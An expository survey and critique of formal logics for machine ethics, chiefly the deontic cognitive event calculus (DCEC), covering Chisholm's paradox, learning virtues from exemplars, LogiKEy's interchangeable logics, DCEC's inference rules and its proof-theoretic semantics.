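Most practical rules apply only under certain conditions. In *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) describe the "ought" operator that DCEC uses for such rules, and claim that it avoids the usual contradictions of standard deontic logic (SDL). In outline, O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, agent a ought to bring about χ if φ holds.

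Exceptions can still cause trouble. Let one norm be that R2 ought to give the drug if the patient is in pain, and another that R2 ought not to give it if she is in pain and allergic to it:

- O(R2, t, pain, give)
- O(R2, t, pain ∧ allergy, ¬give)

DCEC has a rule for deriving an agent's intention from a conditional duty. It applies when the agent has the duty, believes it has the duty, and believes the condition holds. If R2 believes that the patient is in pain and allergic, it can infer that she is in pain, so the rule applies to both norms. R2 then intends both to give the drug and not to give it.

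The drafters can prevent this by changing the first condition to "in pain and not allergic". But R2 then has to establish that a person has no allergy before it has a duty to relieve their pain, and every further exception adds something else to rule out. A short rule in English can therefore become a long formula that R2 needs many facts to apply.

The group kept working on such questions. RAIR Lab's *Publication List* includes a 2018 paper that links values to ethical principles in a logic of this family and a 2020 paper on the meaning of culture-bound norms for robots.

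### Virtue learned from admired agents

Virtue ethics seems to be the hardest major ethical theory to write as axioms, because it evaluates character before actions. In one common summary, the best action is the one a virtuous person would perform. Govindarajulu and colleagues suggest that if virtues are stable and make behavior predictable, people might find virtuous robots easier to understand than utilitarian or duty-based ones, but they don't recommend virtue ethics over its rivals.

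They chose a version by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Someone can use the word "water" correctly without knowing what water is made of, by pointing to a sample and meaning whatever is like that. Zagzebski holds that people learn moral terms in a similar way, by pointing to exemplars they admire, such as saints or heroes. They then study the exemplars to find out their traits.

To mechanize this, Govindarajulu and colleagues first need a definition of admiration. They adapt one from a psychological model of emotions. Agent a admires b's action when a is disposed to react emotionally at that time and believes all of the following:

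- a and b are different agents.
- The action has positive total value.
- The action brings about no state of affairs with negative value.

The function ν(a, f, t) gives the value of a state f for agent a at time t. Adding up ν over all agents gives the overall value μ(f, t). The total value of an action is the value of the states it starts minus the value of the states it ends, summed over every moment up to some horizon.

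An exemplar is an agent whose actions have triggered the learner's admiration at least n times. An agent has a type of action as a trait if it has faced at least m situations where it had alternatives and performed an action of that type in a large fraction of them. The learner generalizes over the situations in which the exemplar displays a trait and associates the trait with the generalized situation. For example, if the exemplar is truthful when talking with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the learner associates truthfulness with talking to anyone.

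The tool for generalizing is anti-unification, which replaces the parts where expressions differ with a variable. From hungry(jack) and hungry(jill), it produces hungry(x). In the paper's worked example, an honest seller calls a broken item broken and an unbroken item unbroken. From these two observations the learner obtains

⟨holds(x, t), happens(utter(x), t)⟩

The intended meaning is that one should always state the condition of the item correctly, but the formula doesn't limit x to the condition of items for sale. Taken literally, it pairs the trait with every state of affairs, so the seller would also announce unrelated facts, such as the weather and the contents of the till.

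More strangely, under the definition of admiration, whether a robot recognizes a hero would depend on how a programmer chose to describe death. Suppose a nurse dies while carrying five patients out of a fire. If the programmer writes in the event calculus that her action starts the state "the nurse is dead", which has negative value, then nobody can admire the action, however many people she saved. Suppose the programmer writes instead that her action ends the state "the nurse is alive". The third condition covers only states that an action starts, so it doesn't apply, and her action can be admired.

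It is also unclear whether this is still virtue ethics. Govindarajulu and colleagues criticize Thomas Hurka's earlier formal account partly because nobody had shown that it differed from consequentialism. Hurka starts from good and bad states of affairs and defines virtue as loving the good ones and hating the bad ones. Govindarajulu and colleagues start from numerical values for states of affairs, so their account seems at least as open to the same criticism. They acknowledge that the nature and source of these numbers remain open questions, and that the field lacks realistic case studies.

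The larger problem for the Rensselaer program is that the robot itself extends the code by generalizing from a few observations. The group had warned against this kind of inductive reasoning as a basis for trust. A prover could still verify that an action fits a learned trait, but not that the trait was worth learning. Overseers could restore human selection by reviewing each learned trait before the robot used it, but the learning would then lose much of its convenience.

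### Whether a new code needs a new logic

All these codes required something that SDL lacks.

| Code | What it needs beyond SDL |
|---|---|
| The four hospital codes | an "ought" that attaches to an agent |
| Asimov's first law | quantifiers over agents and states of affairs |
| Divine commands | an operator for commands and an axiom that the list is complete |
| The ethical hierarchy | categories above and below duty |
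| Rules with contexts | a conditional "ought" |
| Virtue from exemplars | values, emotions, traits and a method of learning |

The group's slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* give another example: "If the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have thrived." The ordinary conditional P → Q is true whenever P is false. Since the robot was not more empathetic, the formulas for this sentence and for "If the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have died" are both true. A code that assigns blame based on what would otherwise have happened therefore needs a stronger conditional, and the group added a more expressive logic on top of DCEC for such cases.

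Changing the ethical code often forces a change of logic, and changing the logic can also alter the code. When Furbach and colleagues rewrote the hospital codes in standard deontic logic (SDL), the new versions no longer assigned the duties to the robots.

The group can reasonably reply that its general method treats the logic itself as a variable. In its 2006 paper, the group expected each new logic to be easier to implement than the last. It also designed the family of logics that includes DCEC to be easy to extend. This makes the method fairly neutral between ethical theories, but it doesn't mean that a hospital can replace one file of axioms and leave the rest of its robot unchanged. If the new code brings new rules of inference, somebody has to implement them and check that they don't make bad conclusions provable.

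### LogiKEy and codes that contradict themselves

LogiKEy, a European framework, is designed to let users exchange one logic for another. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) describe it in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. It has three layers, with logics at the bottom, ethical and legal theories in the middle, and applications at the top. Someone who finds a problem in an application can change the theory or the logic under it. By contrast, they describe existing approaches as tied to rather specific logics. *Computational Meta-Ethics*, an earlier work on machines that reason about moral reasoning, also implemented different logics as separate modules.

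LogiKEy does this by translating every logic into higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as things. A statement becomes a property of possible worlds, and the user defines each operator by specifying when formulas built with it are true. For SDL, ○P is true at a world w if P is true at every world that is ideal relative to w. Axiom A3 follows if every world has at least one such ideal world. To switch to another deontic logic, the user replaces a few definitions and keeps the same general-purpose provers.

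DCEC would not fit this technique easily, because the Rensselaer group rejects possible-worlds semantics for it and defines its operators by their rules of inference. LogiKEy can also encode a logic through its syntax and proof rules, but Benzmüller and colleagues warn that such encodings usually make automated proof harder.

Their main small example, a simplified piece of European data protection law, shows why one might want to change the logic under a code. Firms ought to process protected data lawfully. If they fail to, they ought to erase the data, and if they comply, they ought to keep it. In the example, a firm has processed Peter's data unlawfully. These rules have the same structure as Chisholm's paradox. Using standard deontic logic (SDL), the provers proved that the firm ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase it, and that someone ought to kill Mary, who has nothing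 to do with the case.

The researchers then used system E, a logic by Lennart Åqvist. Its formula ○(ψ/φ) means that ψ ought to be so given φ, and it is true when ψ holds in all the best worlds in which φ holds. The rules become:

- ○(lawful/protected)
- ○(erase/protected ∧ ¬lawful)
- ○(¬erase/protected ∧ lawful)

In the best worlds where the law protects the data, the firm processes it lawfully and keeps it. In the best worlds where the firm has already processed the data unlawfully, it erases the data. The duties to keep and to erase now have different conditions, so they don't conflict. A model finder confirmed that the rules are consistent and produced a counter-model showing that the duty to kill Mary doesn't follow from them.

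System E does not resolve conflicts between rules that apply under the same condition. If both ○(p/φ) and ○(¬p/φ) hold, every best φ-world would have to make p both true and false, so there are no best φ-worlds. Every statement then holds vacuously in all of them, so given φ, someone ought to kill Mary. Only obligations conditional on φ are affected, which is better than in SDL, but a person still has to decide which rule to drop. Running the model finder on a draft code before any robot uses it is a useful safeguard.

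A larger case study started from an ethical theory and then assembled the logic needed to express it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and must grant that right to every other such agent. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded the argument in a proof assistant. They needed conditional obligations, a treatment of words like "I" whose reference depends on the speaker, and quantifiers over properties. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes the result as a combination of expressive nonclassical logics. The software exposed some minor problems in the argument and verified that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the formalized premises, though not that the premises are true.

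Changing the logic can limit what the tools can answer. When a master's student embedded a temporal logic of agency related to Horty's, the model finders did not respond to comparable tests, because that logic needs infinite models and the tools search only for finite ones. This would be a serious loss for overseers, who depend on counter-models for negative answers. LogiKEy's designers left deployment in cars, homes and social robots to future research, so it has been used more to test ethical theories than to test machines.

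Recent work has continued to build logics around particular ethical theories. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a dedicated logic for Kant's formula of universal law, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. It cites several earlier formalizations of Kant's ethics, including one of a different formulation of the categorical imperative. Someone who wants to give a robot a Kantian code therefore has to choose which version of Kant's ethics to use, as well as which logic.

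### Views that resist axioms

Moral particularists deny that ethics rests on general principles. On their view, a feature that counts in favor of an action in one case can count against it in another, and no list of exceptions will ever be complete. A prover can be given particular verdicts, such as the verdict that it was wrong to withhold this drug from this patient on Tuesday. But without a general rule, it can't derive a verdict about another patient on Wednesday, so the robot would have to consult its overseers about each new case. Learning from exemplars doesn't help much either, because the learner stores a generalization.

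Even people who accept principles may doubt that a machine can follow them. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following the laws of war is far more demanding than it appears, because the rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. The 2006 paper's battlefield rule is that robots must not harm non-combatants, "save perhaps for certain very special cases". For a prover to apply this rule, someone must spell out those cases and supply a test for who counts as a non-combatant.

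Bringsjord and colleagues reply that it isn't fair to ask their method to work for any robot in any environment. They claim only to regulate behavior that is open to ethical analysis, and their advice against life-or-death deployment covers the places where nobody can state a code. This is a responsible answer, but they also call such places "amoral territory". A particularist would dispute this and say that an intensive care unit is full of moral considerations but has no code. If that view is right, the group's advice would keep robots out of intensive care, the setting the group chose for its example.

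### Who chooses

The group leaves the choice of code to human overseers. It seems to expect reasonable choices, since it says any candidate theory will tend to treat harm to humans as unacceptable except in extreme cases. Yet one of its own hospital codes calls for ending a patient's life support to obtain her organs. The 2006 paper uses Asimov's laws to illustrate what a code is, but Bringsjord later rejected them because a robot surgeon would routinely have to harm people to save them. A prover would have correctly enforced both the hospital code and Asimov's laws.

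In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) try to give overseers less choice over the ethical code. They assume that actions are based on reasons, and derive ethical principles from the formal properties that reasons must have to be coherent. If the derivation works, part of the code follows from the requirements of rational action, and overseers are not free to replace that part with a utilitarian one. A convinced utilitarian would presumably dispute the theory of action the derivation starts from, rather than the code itself.

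Another approach is to admit several codes at once. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a proposed smart home in which each stakeholder has a set of norms. When the norms conflict, software weighs the arguments and looks for an agreement. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and what counts as winning an argument. In a hospital, the possible stakeholders would include the patients, who might not share the religion or ethical theory of the people who run it. The 2006 method specifies what overseers must do with a code once they have one, but not how to choose the overseers or settle disputes between them.

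## The language and rules of the deontic cognitive event calculus

The Rensselaer group built DCEC because simpler logics yield contradictions when used to represent two everyday stories. Standard deontic logic (SDL) yields one when a man neglects a duty, and first-order logic yields one when a detective has yet to learn a killer's name.

### Chisholm's paradox, line by line

Bringsjord and colleagues told Roderick Chisholm's puzzle with a surgeon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* has the more familiar version, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbors. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Lines 1 to 4 are the story, and the rest follows in SDL:

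1. ○g. Jones ought to go.
2. ○(g → t). It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
3. ¬g → ○¬t. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them.
4. ¬g. He does not go.
5. ○(g → t) → (○g → ○t), an instance of axiom A2.
6. ○g → ○t, by modus ponens from lines 2 and 5.
7. ○t, from lines 1 and 6.
8. ○¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
9. ○t → ¬○¬t, an instance of axiom A3.
10. ¬○¬t, from lines 7 and 9.
11. ○¬t ∧ ¬○¬t, from lines 8 and 10.

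The trouble comes from using two different ways to derive a plain duty from a conditional one, each of which looks reasonable alone. Line 7 relies on the premise that Jones ought to go, and line 8 on the premise that he doesn't go.

Rewording the conditionals doesn't fix SDL. Furbach and colleagues' versions with the thief avoided the contradiction only by making one of the rules redundant, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same dilemma in many similar systems. The form ○(p → q) also captures "p commits one to q" poorly, because anything impermissible would then commit us to everything, as McNamara (2010) points out in *Supplement to Deontic Logic*. For example, if a robot ought not to steal morphine, it follows in SDL that it ought to be that if the robot steals morphine, it sets fire to the ward.

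Philosophers have tried to solve Chisholm's paradox by changing the ought-operator, changing "if", and adding agents or time. DCEC combines several of these ideas, because its "ought" takes an agent, a time and a condition. Saint Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, argue that the paradox has no single solution because it contains several separate problems, including how to formalize conditional oughts and how to distinguish generic oughts from nongeneric ones.

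### The killer and the knife

The argument about knowledge comes from the appendix to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. A detective, a, knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but has not found out who owns it. In fact, Moe does. Suppose that a programmer treats "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate, K:

1. Moe = owner(knife). Moe owns the knife.
2. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). The detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer.
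3. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)). The detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from lines 1 and 2, by putting one name for Moe in place of another.
5. A contradiction, from lines 3 and 4.

Lines 1 to 3 are all true, so the error is in line 4. First-order logic allows the swap anywhere, even inside "knows". The RAIR Lab found the same problem in the event calculus, a first-order theory of change, when it considered representing beliefs as states that can begin and end.

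In DCEC, K is a modal operator, and the prover cannot swap names inside it just because they refer to the same person. Killer(Moe) follows from what the detective knows only if the detective also knows that Moe owns the knife. A DCEC rule then adds Killer(Moe) to the detective's knowledge.

The proof discredits this encoding, but not first-order logic as a whole. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, programmers can describe the entire proof theory of a modal logic in first-order logic, and the result is accurate but can be "excruciatingly slow".

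### Sorts, events and fluents

DCEC is a sorted logic, which means that every term has a type, as in many programming languages. The types rule out meaningless statements, such as one in which a moment administers a drug.

| Sort | What belongs to it | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | humans and other actors | r2, h2 |
| Moment | points in time | 8:00 |
| Event | anything that happens | a power cut |
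| ActionType | a kind of action, whoever does it and whenever | give(drug, h2) |
| Action | an event in which an agent performs an action type | action(r2, give(drug, h2)) |
| Fluent | a state that can hold at one time and not at another | pain(h2) |

Agents, actions and action types are the group's additions. The other sorts come from the event calculus, which supplies DCEC's account of the physical world. Its main vocabulary is:

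- happens(e, t): event e happens at t.
- holds(f, t): fluent f holds at t.
- initiates(e, f, t) and terminates(e, f, t): event e, at t, starts or ends f.
- clipped(t₁, f, t₂): something ends f between t₁ and t₂.

The calculus also has symbols for what holds initially and for which of two moments comes first. Its central principle is that states last until something ends them. If an event at t₁ initiates f, and nothing clips f between t₁ and t₂, then f holds at t₂. For example, if robot R2 gives patient H2 a painkiller at 8:05, which initiates relief(h2), and nothing ends the relief before 9:00, a prover can conclude that it still holds at 9:00.

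Nobody can list everything that didn't happen in that hour, so event calculus reasoners normally assume that the only relevant events are those on record. If someone adds that H2 vomited up the pill at 8:10, the conclusion about 9:00 no longer follows. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that provability in DCEC is non-monotonic for this reason. This weakens the guarantee that attracted the group to proof in 2006, because a conclusion can be false even when every premise on record is true, if the record is missing an event.

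### Operators for minds and duties

On top of the event calculus, DCEC has operators for what agents think, say and owe:

- P(a, t, φ): at t, agent a perceives that φ.
- K(a, t, φ) and B(a, t, φ): a knows, or believes, that φ.
- C(t, φ): φ is common knowledge, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
- S(a, b, t, φ): a tells b that φ. S(a, t, φ) is a public announcement.
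- D(a, t, φ) and I(a, t, φ): a desires, or intends, that φ.
- O(a, t, φ, ψ): at t, a ought to bring about ψ if φ holds.

Operators can be nested. For example, K(nurse, t, B(r2, t, holds(pain(h2), t))) means that the nurse knows that R2 believes H2 is in pain. Using such formulas doesn't commit anyone to the view that robots have minds. Vacura (2020), in *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context*, describes an ontology inspired by DCEC, which he applied to autonomous vehicles. He holds that it is enough to treat machine beliefs and desires as useful instruments of description.

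The obligation operator has four arguments. The agent a has the duty, t is the time at which a has it, φ is the condition, and ψ is what a must do or refrain from doing. A hospital rule for R2 looks like this in full:

O(r2, 8:00, holds(pain(h2), 8:00), happens(action(r2*, give(drug, h2)), 8:05))

In English, the formula means that at 8:00, R2 has a duty to itself give H2 the drug at 8:05 if she is in pain at 8:00. The star on r2 means that R2 must think of the agent as itself. To state a standing rule, one puts a quantifier over moments in front of the formula and replaces the clock times with t and t + 5.

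In the published grammar, ψ is always an action by the agent or the absence of one, so a duty to bring about a result, such as H2's being free of pain, has to be written as a duty to act. The group doesn't always follow this rule. In the trolley example in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the agent's duty is that two people never be dead, which the paper's own grammar doesn't allow.

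DCEC has no separate operator for permission. One can express a prohibition as a duty not to act, and permission as the absence of that duty: ¬O(a, t, φ, ¬ψ). However, the 2014 list of rules, reproduced in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, has no counterpart to SDL's axiom A3, so a prover cannot derive from R2's duty to give the drug that giving it is permissible. Overseers must either add an axiom for this or count an action as permissible when the prover fails to derive a particular formula. The group's later work on double effect takes the second approach, which is a weaker safeguard than the proof of permission the group required in 2006.

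Jones's story now looks like this, with "need" for the neighbors' needing help and "go" and "tell" for his two actions:

- O(jones, t, need, go)
- O(jones, t, go, tell)
- O(jones, t, ¬go, ¬tell)
- need ∧ ¬go

In SDL, a duty to tell follows from Jones's duty to go and his duty to tell if he goes. No rule of DCEC allows that step, so Jones has a duty to tell only if he goes. His duty not to tell applies if he does not go, and the formulas do not contradict one another.

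The group gives no derivations to support its claim that the operator avoids SDL's usual contradictions. Adding a place for the condition isn't enough by itself, since van der Torre and Tan discuss similar paradoxes in other deontic logics with conditional operators. DCEC avoids the contradiction here mainly because it has so few rules for O.

### The rules of inference

DCEC includes the usual natural deduction rules for first-order logic. Its other rules, which the group calls inference schemata, govern the operators. In this table, the prover may derive what is to the right of ⇒ from what is to the left. The rules keep the group's numbering.

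| Schema | Symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R_K | K(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ, t₁ ≤ t₂ ⇒ K(a, t₂, φ) | From then on, agents know whatever follows from what they know. |
| R_B | B(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ, t₁ ≤ t₂ ⇒ B(a, t₂, φ) | The same is true of belief. |
| R1 | ⇒ C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)) | It is common knowledge that perceiving leads to knowing. |
| R2 | ⇒ C(t, K(a, t, φ) → B(a, t, φ)) | It is common knowledge that knowing leads to believing. |
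| R3 | C(t, φ) ⇒ K(a₁, t₁, … K(aₙ, tₙ, φ) …), for times from t on | From common knowledge one can derive who knows that who knows it, to any depth. |
| R4 | K(a, t, φ) ⇒ φ | Whatever anyone knows is true. |
| R12 | S(s, h, t, φ) ⇒ B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)) | Hearers believe that speakers believe what they say. |
| R13 | I(a, t, ψ), t < t′ ⇒ P(a, t′, ψ) | Agents later perceive what they intended. |
| R14 | O(a, t, φ, ψ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, ψ)), B(a, t, φ) ⇒ K(a, t, I(a, t, ψ)) | Agents who recognize a real duty knowingly intend to fulfill it. |

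Rules R5 to R10 concern ordinary logical steps, such as modus ponens, when the logic behind them is common knowledge.

A dinner party shows how the rules combine. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) imagine a guest called Robert at a stone mansion, who works out what his hosts want him to think of them. In a talk in Delhi the same year, *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019) presented an automated derivation for this case. It has two premises. It is common knowledge that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy, and that Robert perceives his host displaying wealth. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

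1. Robert perceives his host displaying wealth (from the premise about Robert, by R3 and R4).
2. He therefore knows that his host is displaying wealth (R1).
3. He also knows that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy (R3).
4. So he knows that his host is wealthy (R_K), and believes it (R2).
5. The host can go through the same steps, because the premises are common knowledge, and so believes that Robert believes it.
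6. Robert can work this out too, so he believes that his host believes that he believes it.

In the story, the hosts may not be wealthy; they only know what Robert will conclude. But R4, applied to line 4, proves that the host *is* wealthy, because the premises treat a rule of thumb as common knowledge, which in DCEC has to be true. Under R1, whatever an agent perceives must also be true. If a robot's camera reads "painkiller" on a vial of insulin, programmers must record the reading as a belief, because recording it as a perception would allow a proof that the vial contains a painkiller.

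Other rules idealize in similar ways. Under R12, a hearer always takes the speaker to be sincere. Vacura wants a model to allow for agents who mislead others, such as a driver who signals a right turn and starts to turn left.

Under R_B, beliefs also never lapse. If R2 believes at 8:00 that the vial holds a painkiller, it still believes at 9:00 that the vial held a painkiller at 8:00, even after learning that it held insulin all along. R2's beliefs are then inconsistent, so every formula follows from them, and by R_B it believes every formula. The group concedes that people's beliefs are not closed under proof and offers the rule as a model of more deliberate agents, such as organizations, but organizations also revise their beliefs.

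Rule R15 on the 2014 list lets the prover replace the condition of a duty with an equivalent one. As printed, it requires only that φ ↔ ψ, which is true whenever both conditions happen to hold. If H2 is in pain and today is Tuesday, the prover can turn R2's duty to give the drug if she is in pain into a duty to give it if it is Tuesday. The 2017 list omits this rule.

### From a duty to an intention

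R14 is the rule that connects ethics to behavior. Let "pain" stand for the condition in the hospital rule and "give" for the action it requires. If R2 notices the pain and knows the rule, the proof goes as follows:

1. B(r2, 8:00, pain), given.
2. B(r2, 8:00, O(r2, 8:00, pain, give)), given.
3. O(r2, 8:00, pain, give), given.
4. K(r2, 8:00, I(r2, 8:00, give)), by R14.
5. I(r2, 8:00, give), by R4.
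6. P(r2, 8:05, give), by R13.
7. K(r2, 8:05, give), by R1.
8. give, by R4.

The pain on line 1 doesn't have to be real, but the duty on line 3 does. If H2 is asleep and R2 mistakes her snoring for moaning, R2 forms the same intention. This suits a robot, which can act only on its own view of the situation. Whether the duty is real matters mostly to overseers who reason about R2 from outside, because R2 cannot compare its beliefs about its duties with the duties themselves.

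Lines 4 to 8 build an assumption of compliance into the logic. In the 2006 hospital example, Bringsjord and colleagues had to state as a premise that the robots do what they ought to do. In DCEC this follows from general rules, so anyone who uses the logic accepts it. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018) present a version of it as a theorem: if an agent has a conditional duty and believes it has that duty, then the required thing would happen if the agent believed that the condition held. The rules they cite for it, R4 and R14, establish only the intention. Deriving the action also requires R13 and R1.

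They acknowledge that R13 "does not take into account agents that could fail to carry out their intentions". This is a large omission for robots, which can drop things, run out of battery or find doors locked. DCEC would prove at 8:00 that R2 gives the drug at 8:05, whatever happens to R2 in between.

The assumption also brings Chisholm's problem back. If Jones believes that his neighbors need help and that he ought to go if they do, then he intends to go by R14, and he goes by R13, R1 and R4. But in Chisholm's story he doesn't go. With these rules, DCEC can describe Jones consistently only if he is unaware of his duty or of his neighbors' need. The logic makes it impossible for someone to know what he ought to do and not do it, although this is common and the group itself used the calculus to model weakness of will.

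Conflicting norms have the same effect. R2's norms for a patient who is in pain and allergic made it intend both to give the drug and not to give it. By the later steps, R2 then both gives the drug and does not give it, so every formula becomes provable. Contradictory beliefs cause a less obvious problem. They lead R2 to believe that every condition holds, so it intends to carry out all its conditional duties, including those for a fire when there is no fire.

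*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) gives a milder rule, in a small fragment of DCEC with operators only for belief, obligation and goals. An agent that believes φ, and believes that it ought to bring about ψ if φ, acquires ψ as a goal. The agent need not actually have this duty, and no rule leads from a goal to an action. Conflicting norms would give R2 conflicting goals, which its planner would have to resolve, but they would not produce a contradiction about what R2 does. This seems to be the better rule for a robot, but the logic no longer implies that the robot will do its duty, so engineers must establish that in some other way.

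### From the false-belief task to DCEC*

DCEC developed from a logic that did not represent obligations. Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the first cognitive event calculus in *Toward formalizing common-sense psychology* (2008) to model the false-belief task. In a common version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and then Anne moves it to a box. A child who has watched everything must predict where Sally will look when she returns. Young children tend to point to the box because they do not separate Sally's belief from their own.

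The operators distinguish the two. Sally perceives the marble going into the basket, so she knows and believes that it is there. States persist until something ends them, and she perceives nothing that ends this one, so she believes on her return that the marble is still in the basket. The child perceives both moves and therefore knows that the marble is in the box. The prediction about Sally assumes she believes that nothing happened that she didn't see. That assumption would be wrong for someone who leaves a marble with a known prankster.

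Arkoudas and Bringsjord used their logic to build virtual characters that pass the test. The group later addressed harder versions, in which the person who leaves is secretly watching when the object is moved, so the other person has a false belief about what the first person believes.

Adding the obligation operator turned the cognitive event calculus into a deontic one. The variant DCEC* has a sort called Self and adds the star from the hospital rule, which turns an agent's name into a term by which that agent refers to itself. Philosophers call beliefs expressed with such a term *de se*. Suppose R2 is unit 0417 but does not know it. If R2 reads a ward list that assigns the drug round to unit 0417, it believes that unit 0417 has a duty, but not that it has one itself. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues argue that moral competence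 in a social world requires this kind of self-consciousness. They give the example of a mouse, which cannot tell itself that it ought to share its cheese.

In the 2014 form of R14, the star requires the agent to believe that it *itself* has the duty. The 2017 form uses the agent's plain name. Read literally, the 2017 form makes R2 intend to do the drug round as soon as it believes that unit 0417 should, even if it doesn't know that it is unit 0417. The group introduced the star to mark this distinction, which the 2017 rule no longer makes.

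Another variant has the stronger conditionals needed for claims about what would otherwise have happened. In the 2014 paper on weakness of will, parts of which *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* reproduces, the group calls it DCEC*_CL, for "conditional logic". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord worked out one such conditional in their 2018 paper. They write φ ↪ ψ for "if φ had been the case, ψ would have been", and count it as provable from a set of premises when some of those premises are consistent with φ and, together with φ, imply ψ. (It is also provable when φ contradicts itself.)

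In their simple example, the premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To work out what would follow if Socrates were not mortal, one can drop the premise that he is human and keep the other. It then follows that he would not be human. With the ordinary conditional, any conclusion would follow.

The definition makes too many counterfactuals provable, though. One can also drop the premise that all humans are mortal, keep the premise that Socrates is human, and prove that if he were not mortal, he would still be human. The 2018 paper holds that two such conclusions can be combined, which would make him both human and not human, although its own definition excludes that result. The same problem arises with the officer who would have thrived if the robot had been more empathetic. Suppose the premises include a law that empathy would have saved him and the fact that he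 died. One can prove that he would have lived by keeping only the law, or that he would have died anyway by keeping only the fact. The definition doesn't determine which premise to drop, which a court would want to know.

In *Contextual Deontic Cognitive Event Calculi for Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2018) presented a further family of variants with Bertram Malle of Brown University and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts.

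### Meaning without possible worlds

DCEC's rules of inference give its formulas their meaning. The Rensselaer group rejects the possible-worlds semantics that most modal logics use, in which an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. RAIR Lab's recipe for a cognitive calculus starts with a logic that has a language, rules of inference and a semantics, adds operators for mental states, and deletes the semantics. Logicians call defining meaning through rules of inference "proof-theoretic semantics", and it works well for a word like "and". Someone who can infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and infer each part from the whole, seems to know everything about what "and" means.

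In the Delhi talk, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accepted possible worlds as an account of necessity and possibility but rejected them as an account of mental states. They said that possible worlds are cognitively unrealistic, and that knowledge requires an argument or justification, which is hard to represent with worlds. In their 2018 paper, they add that some conceptions of a possible world are provably inconsistent.

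The point about justification is the strongest, because a proof shows the steps by which an agent came to know something, and a set of worlds does not. The charge of being unrealistic also applies to DCEC. Possible worlds are usually called unrealistic because they make agents know every logical truth, however complicated. R_K has the same result, since a theorem follows from no premises and every agent therefore knows it. As for inconsistency, logicians can use possible worlds without a theory of what worlds are, as the mathematics requires only a set of points and a relation between them.

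Deleting the semantics removes the usual test of whether the rules are sound. Logicians normally show that a set of rules is sound by proving that it never leads from true formulas to a false one, which requires a definition of truth that does not mention the rules. If the rules define what the operators mean, they are correct by definition. The philosopher Arthur Prior illustrated the danger of this in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". Its rules allow one to infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q", so any statement follows from any other. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* allows any extension of DCEC for which a new construct has "appropriate inference schemata". Whether an extension is acceptable then depends on what counts as "appropriate", and this cannot be judged one rule at a time. R13 and R14, for example, look sensible separately but can have unacceptable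 results together.

The rules could be tested without possible worlds, for example by proving that they never yield a contradiction from consistent premises of some suitable kind. But the 2006 method also relied on counter-models to show that an action's permissibility does *not* follow from a code, and a model finder needs a definition of truth to identify a counter-model. DCEC has the standard definition for its first-order part but none for its operators.

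Govindarajulu and Bringsjord began to fill this gap in the Delhi talk. Their aim there was to merge the conflicting beliefs of many agents, which raises problems like those in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. They defined truth for a small fragment with only "not", "or" and belief, which leaves out quantifiers, times and duties. A structure in this semantics has two parts: a set Γ of ordinary propositional formulas, and a further structure for each agent, which represents what that agent believes. The definition is:

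- A formula without belief operators is true in a structure if Γ proves it.
- B(a, φ) is true if φ is true in a's structure.
- ¬φ is true if φ is not true.
- φ ∨ ψ is true if φ is true or ψ is true.

Suppose that Γ for a ward contains "H2 is in pain", while the nurse's structure contains "H2 is not in pain". Then "H2 is in pain" and "the nurse believes that H2 is not in pain" are both true. Using this definition, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proved that resolution, a rule that many theorem provers rely on, preserves truth, and stated the same result for resolution inside an agent's beliefs. These count as soundness results because the definition of belief doesn't depend on the rule being tested.

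The clauses overlap as printed in the slides. If Γ is empty, it proves neither p nor ¬p, so ¬p is not true by the first clause but true by the clause for negation. Applying the clauses for "not" and "or" only to formulas that contain beliefs avoids this conflict.

A deeper limitation concerns beliefs about beliefs, which are DCEC's specialty. Each agent has only one structure, so a nurse who has no idea whether the doctor suspects pneumonia counts as believing that the doctor doesn't suspect it. She also can't believe that the doctor suspects either pneumonia or flu unless she believes that the doctor suspects pneumonia or believes that the doctor suspects flu. Possible worlds handle both cases easily, because several worlds can be compatible with the nurse's information.

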